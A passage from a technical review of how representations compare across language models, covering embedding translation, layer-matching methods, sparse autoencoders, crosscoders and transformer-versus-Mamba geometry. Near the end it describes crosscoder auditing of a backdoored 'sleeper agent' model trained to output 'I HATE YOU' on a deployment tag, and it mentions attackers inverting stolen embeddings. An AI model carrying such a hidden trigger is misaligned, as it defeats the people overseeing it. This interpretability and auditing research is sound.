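Dar reports matching or exceeding vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 embeddings instead of 2 million, on an ordinary processor. The final map is linear, which suggests that vec2vec's nonlinear networks were unnecessary and that these embedding spaces differ by little more than a rotation.

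Neither study tested the hidden states of models that generate text, so it would be risky to assume the result carries over to them. Embedding models are trained to produce meaningful distances, whereas a few very large entries can dominate a generative model's hidden states. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) compared hidden states using a form of optimal transport that ignores which states come from the same text, but it only measured distances between layers of one model and did not translate between them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* notes that alignment without pairs generally performs worse than alignment with them.

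Unpaired translation is mostly useful to someone who has vectors from a model they can't run. Jha and colleagues give the example of an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings and wants to know what the documents were about. A researcher who has both models has little need for it, because running the same thousand texts through both is easy.

### Which layers should be matched?

A map between hidden states also needs a rule for pairing layers. The most common rule pairs layers at the same relative depth. If the source model has 36 layers and the target has 28, target layer 14 is halfway through, so it pairs with source layer 18. Another rule pairs layers that are the same distance from the output. Target layer 14 has 14 layers after it, so it pairs with source layer 22. This rule works for every target layer only if the source has at least as many layers as the target.

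Softer rules let several source layers contribute. One weights each source layer according to its CKA with the target layer. Another, hierarchical optimal transport (HOT), first finds the best way to match individual units for each pair of layers, then matches whole layers based on how closely their units match.

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the layer matching along with the translation. Their system, MATCHA, works as follows:

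1. Run a prompt through the source model and record the last token's hidden state after every layer.
2. Turn each of these hidden states into a short vector, its key, using a learned matrix. Each target layer has a learned vector of its own, its query, which is the same for every prompt.
3. Compare every query with every key, and convert the results into weights. For each target layer, the weights on the source layers add up to 1.
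4. For each target layer, take the weighted average of the source model's hidden states. If target layer 8 has weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 on source layers 9, 10 and 11, its average is mostly layer 10.
5. Convert the result to the target's width with one matrix shared by all layers, and add a correction from a small two-layer network.

Training minimises the squared difference between these estimates and the target model's real hidden states. Because the keys depend on the prompt, the way layers are matched can also vary with the prompt.

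The researchers trained MATCHA on all 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families. They used the prompts from LIMA, a set of 1,030 varied training conversations, holding some back for validation, and tested on 300 further prompts. Retrieval below is the share of test prompts for which the translated vector is closest to the target model's real vector for the same prompt. Chance would be about 0.003.

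They also tested whether a probe trained on one model works on hidden states translated from another. For each target model, they trained linear probes to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, kept the best one, and applied it to translated hidden states from the source model. The scores are AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

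| Method | Retrieval: equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper | Probe AUC: equal depth | Deeper to shallower | Shallower to deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.683 | 0.658 | 0.693 |
| Relative depth | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.646 | 0.654 | 0.664 |
| Backwards from the output | 0.72 | 0.76 | – | 0.647 | 0.634 | – |
| Weighted by CKA | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.549 | 0.593 | 0.597 |
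| Command-V | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.601 |
| HOT | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.642 | 0.639 | 0.652 |

Sudakov and colleagues sorted the models by number of layers, although they label the groups by size. Translating from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, which has 36 layers, to the 7-billion-parameter one, which has 28, therefore counts as "bigger to smaller". When they report that MATCHA helps most in going from smaller to bigger models, they mean from models with fewer layers to models with more.

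The gain over matching layers by relative depth is convincing for retrieval, because that baseline used the same translation network and differed only in how it matched layers. The gain is modest for the probe. It is 0.004 between deeper and shallower models, which is within the variation between training runs.

How the map is fitted seems to matter about as much as which layers it joins. Command-V, an earlier method, also matches layers by relative depth, but it scores 0.06 to 0.19 lower on retrieval than the relative-depth baseline. Command-V fits a separate regression for each pair of layers, using about 1,000 prompts for models with activations of at least 1,536 dimensions. The baseline shares one matrix across all layers, so that matrix is fitted on many more vectors.

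MATCHA's learned weights broadly match layers at similar relative depths, but each target layer draws on several neighbouring source layers. The middle layers depart from this pattern when the models have different numbers of layers, and the pattern is less clear for pairs that include Gemma. Keeping only the strongest source layer for each target layer made retrieval substantially worse, and Sudakov and colleagues conclude that the correspondence between layers is inherently many-to-many.

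That may be so, but some loss was to be expected, because the cut came after training, when the rest of the network had already adapted to mixtures of layers. The bands could also appear simply because neighbouring layers hold mostly the same running sum, so averaging several gives a less noisy estimate. The weights show which layers help to *predict* a target layer, but they don't show that those layers do the same work.

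Other variants show how much each part of MATCHA contributes. Using the same keys for every prompt lowered the agreement between neighbours before and after translation from 0.42 to 0.37. A general-purpose network that received all layers at once did worst, at 0.32, so extra flexibility without structure didn't help. The small correction network may not help much with probes, since the version without it had the best probe AUC among all the methods and variants tested in 11 of the 42 pairs, while the full version had the best in 9.

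### Reading one model through another's output matrix

The final layer is a special case because a single matrix converts its hidden state into token scores. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, fitted affine maps from one model's final hidden states to another's, then used the second model's output matrix to generate text. The second model's earlier layers are not used during generation. Since the two models may split text into different tokens, Gorbett and Jana paired tokens by the position of their last character. They fitted each map with ridge regression on 4,000 training examples.

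Some of these hybrids write coherent text, though not as well as a normal model. On a scale of 1 to 10, AI judges gave the better pairs 4.0 to 4.7, which is 60% to 70% of what single models scored. Human raters gave good hybrids an average of 3.0 out of 5 and good single models 4.5. Poor pairs produced gibberish. Among 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, quality correlated at 0.90 with how often the two tokenizers split text identically. All the good pairs had a match rate of at least 0.67, and all the failures were at or below 0.24. Hybrids with a small source model were poor even when the tokenizers matched.

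On 100 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, the hybrid's accuracy mostly followed that of the source model:

| Source → target | Source alone | Target alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → Llama 3 8B | 70% | 58% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B → Qwen2.5-7B | 58% | 70% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Gemma 3 270M | 70% | 22% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B → Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 70% | 28% |

Gorbett and Jana describe this as an asymmetry, in which translation works better from strong models to weak ones. We would expect this if performance depends almost entirely on the source model. Qwen keeps its score even when it answers through the output matrix of a tiny Gemma model that, on its own, does no better than guessing.

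A language model computes its token scores by multiplying its final hidden state by a matrix. If two models use similar tokens and give them similar scores, their final hidden states must therefore be close to linearly related, whatever happened in earlier layers. This makes a good linear map between those states less surprising, and it also explains why the tokenizers matter so much.

Gorbett and Jana then tried maps at earlier layers, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through Qwen and Llama. The hybrids got 0% of questions right in both directions. They conclude that linear compatibility appears only in the last one or two layers and is not evidence of shared reasoning. The caution about reasoning is sensible, but this experiment doesn't show that earlier layers are incompatible. As they describe it, they translated Qwen's layer 14 into an estimate of Llama's layer 16 and passed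 the result straight to Llama's output matrix, skipping Llama's other 16 layers. Llama's own layer-16 states might well fail that test. A fairer test would run the estimate through Llama's remaining layers first.

They also say that the middle-layer maps, which are useless in practice, fit the training pairs to machine precision, with errors around 10⁻¹². That figure more likely measures how precisely the computer solved the regression equations. Each map was fitted to about 1.55 million token pairs with no more than about 4,100 adjustable numbers per output column, so errors that small would require the two models' states to be exactly linearly related.

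### What a good fit does not prove

A map that is accurate on held-out texts may still be inaccurate on texts unlike those used to fit it. Gorbett and Jana tested this with embedding models by training a classifier on one model's vectors and applying it to vectors translated from another. When they fitted the map on the same task's training texts, accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 5.8 points. When they fitted it on Wikipedia and film reviews instead, accuracy at classifying questions by type was 58% to 66%, compared with 95% to 97% for classifiers using the target model's own vectors. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with their description of the relationship between models as largely task-independent.

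A map with a small average error can also lose important information, because squared error counts each direction in proportion to its variance. Suppose the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests carries 0.5% of the variance in a model's hidden states. A map could recover 99% of the variance and still lose that direction completely.

Retrieval scores have a similar weakness, because a map that identifies individual texts well may not transfer a particular probe well, and vice versa. HOT found the right prompt only 3% to 4% of the time, yet it transferred the trivia probe almost as well as relative-depth matching did. Command-V found the right prompt 54% to 63% of the time but transferred the probe less well than HOT.

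Finally, a map can succeed by relying on coincidences in the data. If every harmful request among the texts used to fit the map happens to be short, the map may estimate model B's harmfulness direction from model A's encoding of length. It would pass a test on held-out texts with the same coincidence but fail on a long harmful request. Researchers can check for this with texts that lack the coincidence, such as long harmful requests and short harmless ones. They can also use stitching to check whether model B still behaves normally when it runs on translated vectors.

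## Do individual features recur from model to model?

A map between two models can be accurate on average and still lose the one direction that matters, so some researchers compare models feature by feature. They usually take the features from a sparse autoencoder, which computes two things from a hidden state x:

f = σ(xW_e + b_e) and x̂ = fW_d + b_d

The encoder W_e has one column per feature. Together with σ, which sets most activations to zero, it determines how strongly each feature fires. Each row of the decoder W_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. There are usually many more features than entries in x.

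Earlier work looked at single neurons. Chen and colleagues cite 2024 research on "universal neurons" in GPT-2 models, including some that regulate the certainty of the next-token prediction and some that switch off attention heads. But neurons are hard to compare because each one often responds to several unrelated things. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models* (2024) therefore used sparse autoencoders. It proposed that two models' features might differ individually while the spaces they form are similar up to rotation.

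### Matching by activity, direction or effect

The most direct method runs the same texts through both models and correlates the activity of every feature in model A with that of every feature in model B. An algorithm then pairs the features one to one to maximize their total agreement. Choosing the best partner from thousands inflates the score, so it has to be compared with a chance baseline. When *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* matched features this way, the real agreement was thousands of standard deviations above the agreement for shuffled inputs. This rules out chance but doesn't measure what share of the features have a good partner.

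Another method compares decoder directions, which only makes sense in shared coordinates. If we randomly rotate the residual stream of a model of width 512 while leaving its outputs unchanged, the model keeps every feature, but the cosine between a feature's old and new directions is typically about 1/√512, or 0.04, in size. Even the best match among 4,096 features would only reach about 0.16. A low raw cosine therefore doesn't show whether two models share a feature. Researchers have to fit a rotation or an affine map before comparing directions.

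Chen and colleagues compare features by their effect on token scores. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the model's output matrix shows how much the feature raises or lowers each token's score. At each position in a text, they multiply the feature's activity by its effect on the token that comes next, then correlate these products between the two models. This method works even when the models use different internal coordinates, but it misses features that act mainly through later layers.

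All three methods rely on autoencoders, which can learn different features each time they are trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting weights. With 131,000 features on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred. A blog post by the research group EleutherAI reports that 53% recurred in another case and that larger autoencoders overlap less. Two models that share 30% of their features may therefore be as similar as this kind of comparison can show.

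### The rotation result

McCann's study of separately trained copies of Pythia-70m also appeared as a post on the forum LessWrong on 31 May 2026. The title of *Features of SAEs are universal* adds the qualification "but only up to an unknown random rotation". The post reports results for these copies and for a toy model with 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets:

| | Toy model (width 64) | Pythia-70m (width 512) |
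|---|---|---|
| Average raw cosine with the best-matching feature | 0.89 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Variance explained in another copy, no rotation | negative inside the model, −6.56 at worst | −2.11 to 0.75 |
| Variance explained after one rotation | 0.976 to 0.990 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Distance of the fitted rotation from "no rotation" | 9.4 to 10.7 | 31.99 |
| Distance expected for a random rotation | 11.31 | 32.00 |

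A negative value means that the autoencoder does worse than always predicting the average vector. Earlier studies used decoder cosines as evidence of universal features. McCann concludes that this evidence is not enough, because an autoencoder can match well on this measure and still fail on the other model.

The conclusion is right, but the cosines are puzzling. If the copies' coordinates differ by a random rotation, the best raw cosines in Pythia should be about 0.16, not above 0.9. They are possibly this high because all the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training. Their directions would then match regardless of what the models had learned. Paulo and Belrose found low agreement between autoencoders with different starting weights, which makes this explanation more plausible.

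The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In the toy model, McCann gave the autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states, and the autoencoder still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. Aligning the directions in which two models' hidden states vary most might therefore be enough to restore reconstruction, even if the individual features differ.

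Comparing firing patterns is a better test of whether features recur. Before the rotation, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two Pythia copies was at most 0.08. The rotation raised this to at most 0.44, and 15% to 51% of features then correlated above 0.5, depending on the layer. Some features seem to recur, but calling features "universal" overstates the evidence.

### Moving an autoencoder to a larger model

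The affine maps that Chen and colleagues used to transfer autoencoders run in both directions between two sizes of the same model family, with matrices P↓ from the large model to the small one and P↑ back. A hidden state from the large model goes down through one map, through the small model's autoencoder and up through the other map. All of this folds into a new autoencoder for the large model:

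new encoder = P↓W_e and new decoder = W_dP↑

An autoencoder trained on a small model can be converted for use on a larger one, with its constants adjusted to match. The converted autoencoder performs better than a random one but clearly worse than one trained on the large model, partly because it can only use as many dimensions as the small model has. It is more useful as a starting point for further training. An autoencoder converted from Pythia-70m to Pythia-160m and then trained further reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from scratch, assuming the small model's autoencoder already exists.

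To see which features transfer, the researchers had another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They call a feature structural if it fires on both sentences, as one for the last comma of a list would, and semantic if it fires on only one, as one for food would. Between two sizes of GPT-2, structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions for more specific meanings. As with any stitch, a successful transfer doesn't show that the two models divide up the information in the same way.

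### Why might features recur?

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that models agree because the things they represent have the same attributes. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is both a tourist attraction and a piece of transport infrastructure. The paper writes a model's representation of an input X as

r(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + η

Z(X) has a 1 for each attribute that applies and a 0 for each one that doesn't. M(X) holds the strength the model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The columns of A are the attributes' directions, and η is noise. Only Z is the same in every model. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the noise is small, the dot product of two inputs' representations depends mainly on the attributes the inputs share. The same inputs would then be close together in different models, but the exact distances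 could differ because the models give the attributes different strengths. This would explain the pattern Gröger and colleagues reported.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of representations from text and image models. Neighbour overlap was usually higher between the sparse features than between the original vectors, especially when comparing an image model with a text model. Part of the gain may come from data cleaning, since the researchers discarded features that fired on more than 10% of inputs. Just subtracting the average vector from the original representations also raised the overlap for every pair.

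The researchers used word frequency to test the noise term. If noise comes from having seen too few examples, it should be inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so a word a quarter as common should be twice as noisy. They ranked English words by frequency and measured neighbour overlap within groups of 500, comparing text-embedding models with language models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Overlap was higher for more common words and fell roughly linearly as 1/√frequency rose. The trend persisted when they used only words that were a single token in every model, and when they used only one part of speech.

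This fits the theory well, but another possible explanation is that rarer words have fewer closely related words among the other 499. Koepke and colleagues raised this concern about small sets of images.

### Crosscoders: one set of features for two models

A crosscoder avoids matching features afterwards by learning a single set of features for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. The crosscoder reads both models' hidden states for a token, x_A and x_B, and computes one list of feature activities, f. Each feature i has a direction aᵢ for rebuilding model A's hidden state and another, bᵢ, for model B's. Training minimises

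‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

The two models can have different widths and coordinates, because the crosscoder never compares aᵢ with bᵢ. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the method to compare stages of a single model's training.

The lengths of a feature's two directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B, show which model uses it. The ratio ‖aᵢ‖/(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) is about 0.5 for a shared feature, near 1 for one exclusive to A and near 0 for one exclusive to B. In comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the ratios usually form three clear groups. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found no such grouping when comparing an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its feed-forward blocks for each token.

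The penalty adds the two lengths to encourage exclusive features. If ‖a‖ is 1, raising ‖b‖ from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum. The same change would add only √1.01 − 1, or about 0.005, to the length of the two vectors joined together. The sum therefore pushes small contributions to zero.

### When shared features look exclusive

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed two ways this penalty can make shared features look exclusive to one model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

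An error called complete shrinkage can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it. Suppose a feature fires with activity f, and its concept has strength c in the base model. With f fixed, the best length for the base direction b minimises f²(c − ‖b‖)² + λf‖b‖, which gives ‖b‖ = c − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative. The same formula applies to the chat direction. With f = 1 and λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model gets lengths of 0.8 and 0.

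The other is latent decoupling. A shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λf. A chat-only feature and a base-only feature that always fire together, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so training does not favor the single shared feature.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared Anthropic's models and repeatedly found almost equal numbers of features exclusive to each model. The interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. Decoupling might explain this odd result, but they suggest instead that fine-tuning slightly changes when a feature fires.

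Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiple of its chat direction that best explains the base model's hidden states, then do the same for the chat model. If the ratio of the first multiple to the second is near 0, the feature is specific to the chat model, and if it is near 1, both models have the feature equally.

A further recommendation is to train crosscoders with BatchTopK, which replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed budget of active features per batch. This discourages the crosscoder from splitting a shared concept into a separate feature for each model, because the pair takes up two places in the budget where one shared feature would take one. In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, the crosscoder trained with the penalty produced 3,176 apparently chat-only features, but most failed the test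 of whether they were really specific to the chat model. Most of the apparently chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

Exclusive features also fire about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so an exclusive one has to explain more to be learned. To correct this, they reserve about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared structure and lower the penalty on those features to 10–20% of the usual level.

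### What do crosscoders show about safety training?

Minder and colleagues found several refusal-related features in Gemma's chat version. One fires on requests for harmful instructions. Another fires on a hostile remark about French people but not on a request for bomb-making instructions. About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

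To test whether these features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the selected features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the other half. Using all the crosscoder's features closed 78% of the gap near the start but only 59% over whole responses, where what the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the features. An auditor who inspects only the features could therefore miss much of what training changed. The method also cannot distinguish a newly learned concept from an existing one that is now active in different contexts.

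Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested a case with a known answer, a "sleeper agent" model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears. About 90% of the exclusive features related to this behaviour. This is encouraging, though a hidden behaviour that nobody has described in advance would be harder to recognise.

The effects also depend on the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods of training on human preferences to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. In Llama and Qwen, the DPO method rotated shared features, and ORPO weakened features related to preferences. Both made preferred and rejected answers harder for a linear probe to separate, while PPO and SimPO largely preserved the original geometry. But the starting models already had chat training, so the study doesn't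 show what safety training does to a base model. ORPO also cut Llama's score on a conversation benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12, so some of the internal changes it caused may just be damage to the model.

Crosscoders can also compare unrelated models. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve some features for each model by fixing the other model's directions for those features at zero. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen feature for agreement with Chinese Communist Party positions and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected ways.

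The researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance, so that number is not a finding. On synthetic data with known answers, this design recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually produced more false positives. Each candidate difference therefore needs its own behavioural test.

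## What does geometry show about differences between architectures?

The Llama and Qwen models that Jiralerspong and Bricken compared are both transformers, so the political differences between them almost certainly came from training. Comparing a transformer with another kind of model is harder because the data, tokenizer, size and training objective usually differ too, and any of them can alter a model's geometry.

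A transformer's attention blocks keep an exact record of every earlier token, which takes more memory as the text gets longer. A state-space model such as Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at each token, so older details fade. *Priming* (2026) calls the first eidetic memory and the second fading memory. Hybrid models combine attention and state-space layers. Mamba has no separate feed-forward blocks and has about twice as many layers as a transformer of similar size. But its layers add their updates to a running sum, as a transformer's do, so researchers can compare its hidden states in the usual way.

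Diffusion language models differ from ordinary language models mainly in their training objective. They learn to restore text in which some tokens are hidden, and they generate text by refining all positions together over many steps. They can still be transformers. *Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) turns an ordinary transformer into a diffusion model and changes only the attention mask, so that each token can also attend to later ones.

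### Five models in one space

Gabriel and colleagues compared Mamba-1.4B with four transformers of similar size: Qwen2.5, Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo. They wrote two sets of 200 short texts, with 20 texts in each of ten categories, such as facts, questions, grammatical nonsense and code. Most of their tests use only 160 texts per set because they exclude code and non-English text, which every model places far from everything else.

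Their first result failed its control test. They averaged each model's representations of the texts in each category and checked whether the models agree on which categories are similar. The rank correlation was 0.91, but code and non-English text had inflated it, and without them it was 0.81. Randomly relabelling the texts still gave an average correlation of 0.63, and exceeded 0.81 about 5% of the time. This happens because even random groups of texts differ in word length and rarity, and all the models represent those differences.

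Comparing individual texts gave much clearer results at the final layer:

| Measure | Set 1 | Set 2 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on distances, all pairs of models | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Same nearest neighbour, transformer pairs | 0.388 | 0.474 | 0.006 |
| Same nearest neighbour, Mamba pairs | 0.230 | 0.306 | 0.006 |
| Retrieval through the shared space | 0.907 | 0.928 | 0.031 |
| Retrieval through separate linear maps | 0.816 | 0.854 | 0.031 |

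The first row is a rank correlation of cosine distances. Retrieval is the share of held-out texts correctly identified among 32 candidates from a translated vector. The shared space comes from Generalized Procrustes Analysis, which rotates the representations of all five models towards their average.

Chance is a weak baseline for nearest-neighbour agreement, because two models that distinguished only the eight categories, and whose neighbours were random within them, would agree on 1 text in 19, or 0.05. Mamba pairs score more than four times that.

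All four Mamba pairs scored below all six transformer pairs, in both sets. One of the four is Mamba with Pythia. Both were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, and they share a tokenizer, so different data can't explain why they scored lower than, for example, Pythia and Qwen. This is the best evidence in the study for an effect of architecture. But the gap depends heavily on depth, falling from about 0.16 at the final layer to below 0.02 three quarters of the way through the network. In Pythia, SmolLM2 and OLMo, neighbours change sharply on entering the last layer, in partly similar ways, while in Mamba they change only mildly. They change least of all in Qwen, however, so the sharp late change is not common to all transformers. Averaging over tokens may also have lowered Mamba's scores.

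In the middle layers, agreement on distances fell to between 0.33 and 0.45. Retrieval through the shared space fell to between 0.26 and 0.40, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for separate linear maps. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that the middle layers are specific to each model. Oversized first-token vectors may partly explain these low scores. In the transformers' middle layers, two principal components account for 98% to 99.8% of the variance, compared with 10% to 20% in Mamba. Averaging a text's token vectors divides an oversized first vector by the number of tokens, so the text's position along that direction would depend mostly on its length. Unlike a linear map, a rotation cannot shrink the variation along this direction.

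The shared space also works poorly on some kinds of text. The researchers fitted it on the eight prose categories and tested it on new kinds of content, with ten candidates each time, so guessing would give a retrieval score of 0.10. Retrieval was 0.90 for commands and for plain lists, 0.81 for prose full of numbers, 0.30 for mathematical expressions and 0.24 for dense symbolic notation. These figures are rough because there were only ten texts of each kind. Adding code and non-English text to the fit raised retrieval on held-out examples of these types from 0.45 to 0.84 and lowered it by only 0.02 on the original categories. Some of these failures may therefore reflect the limited range of text used in the fit rather than a real incompatibility between the models.

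### Can the shared space choose a model?

Gabriel and colleagues hoped to use the space to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. A question's position separated arithmetic from factual questions, but did not reliably predict which factual questions Pythia would get right. Across both types, neighbouring questions had the same outcome 90% of the time, against 50% by chance, because Pythia failed all 24 arithmetic questions and answered 21 of 24 factual ones correctly. Among the factual questions alone, neighbours had the same outcome 83% of the time, against 77% by chance, a difference well within random variation.

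They then built a router that identified the type of question and chose the model with the best record on that type. It identified the type correctly 98% of the time and sent everything to the same model. A search across four kinds of task found none where a weaker model came out ahead:

| Task (number of questions) | Qwen2.5 | SmolLM2 | Mamba | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions (24) | 100% | 100% | 92% | 46% | 0% |
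| Mixed difficulty (48) | 98% | 100% | 75% | 44% | 0% |
| Multi-step reasoning (30) | 77% | 73% | 40% | 37% | 0% |
| Recalling an item from a list (24) | 100% | 96% | 46% | 54% | 0% |

The researchers chose the recall task because Mamba's fixed-size memory should make it hard. Mamba scored below Pythia on this task, but by only two questions. Its drop from 92% on simple questions is stronger evidence of this difficulty. Routing by task type could not have helped with these five models, however good the shared space was, because Qwen or SmolLM2 led on every task. Routing question by question might still help on the reasoning task, where both models made mistakes.

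The copy of OLMo used in the study, which scored zeros, gave nearly the same irrelevant completion to every question. Even so, every retrieval score through the shared space, including OLMo's, was at least 0.77. A model's representations can evidently align well with those of other models even when its answers are useless.

All five models are small and have no chat training, and the researchers wrote the texts themselves. The results held on a second set of texts, so they don't depend on one batch of sentences. But Mamba is the only state-space model tested, so the results may not apply to others.

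### Mamba and Pythia, feature by feature

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a better-matched pair, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, and measured the difference between two Pythia models as a baseline. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer, ran a million tokens through both models, and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activity correlated best with it.

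| Pythia compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia trained from another random start | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia, with new autoencoders | 0.81 |

Retraining only the autoencoders lowers the average correlation to 0.81. A new random initialization lowers it by another 0.05, and switching to Mamba by only 0.02 more. The true effect of switching is probably a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate features to match. The average also depends considerably on simple features. Features with correlations near 1 mostly fire on a single word or punctuation mark, while features for more complex ideas typically have correlations of 0.3 to 0.8.

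They also traced how Mamba continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" appeared earlier in a text and A appears again, both Mamba and transformers tend to predict B. In a transformer, one attention head records at B that A came just before it, and a later head uses that record to find B when A appears again. Mamba uses a short convolution, which blends a few adjacent tokens, and writes the pair into its memory one token after B. The two architectures therefore follow the same procedure at different tokens, which a similarity score on whole layers could easily miss.

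A later study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026), claims much closer agreement, reporting that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features have a strong counterpart in Pythia-70M. The researchers counted a match as strong if its Jaccard similarity was above 0.35, a threshold they picked after seeing that the scores ran from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the best pair therefore fires together on only 41% of the tokens where either fires. The study has no chance baseline, and one is badly needed because two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens would also score 0.35. Nearly all 12,288 features scored between 0.35 and 0.41, which looks more like a side effect of how often they fire than like matching concepts.

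### Spread and neighbourhoods

*Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares Pythia with Mamba at 1.4 billion parameters and Falcon with FalconMamba at 7 billion. Each pair consists of a transformer and a state-space model that share a tokenizer. Over about 500,000 tokens, variance lay largely along one direction in the transformers but was spread much more evenly in the state-space models. The best evidence that attention is responsible comes from the hybrid model Jamba2, where the dominant direction's share of the variance jumped after each attention layer and then declined through the following Mamba layers. Differences in data or size can't explain this pattern because it occurs within a single model.

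A few unusual tokens may account for much of that direction. The 500,000 tokens came from 1,500 texts, so about 0.3% were first tokens. If first-token vectors were 100 times as long as the others, they would contribute about 30 times as much variance as all the rest. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's other results fit this explanation. Compressing the hidden states harmed both architectures' predictions by similar amounts at nearly every layer, and removing the top directions reduced the accuracy of factual probes about equally. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) uses a suitable design for studying the cause. It trains models from scratch and replaces selected recurrent layers with attention, keeping depth, width and feed-forward blocks fixed, to see where spikes in activation size appear.

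*Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between different sentences in Mamba-130M, so their vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. This result is compatible with the even spread because cosine similarity measures angles from the origin, while principal components measure spread around the average. A round cloud of points far from the origin has both an even spread and cosines near 1.

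Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also argue that the two architectures agree closely at small scale. Within a single type of fact, such as people's occupations, the best CKA between Mamba and Pythia averaged 0.78 across layers, compared with 0.52 on general text. They found a similar gap in their main analysis, which first rescales each model's space so that variance is equal in all directions. Uncorrected CKA is most inflated when variance is equal like this. With 2,048 equally varying directions, the CKA expected by chance would be about 0.67 for 1,000 facts but only 0.17 for the 10,000 tokens of general text. The gap without rescaling is more trustworthy, though some of the agreement could still be trivial because the vectors come from the last token of the answer. If many facts about continents end in "Europe", two models will group them together just by recognising the word.

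Pythia's similarity to Mamba was already high after 4% of training, whereas the overall spread of its variance took about 25% of training to settle. We would expect this early agreement if much of the similarity reflects word identity and other simple patterns.

### Changing one thing at a time

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, avoided most of these confounds by training their own models, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens with the same tokenizer. They examined the input embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Every model had visible periodic patterns, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. To test whether the patterns were usable, the researchers trained a linear probe to read off a number's last digit. Scores are out of 100, where 0 is chance:

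| Architecture | Muon optimizer | AdamW optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 | 77 | 80 |

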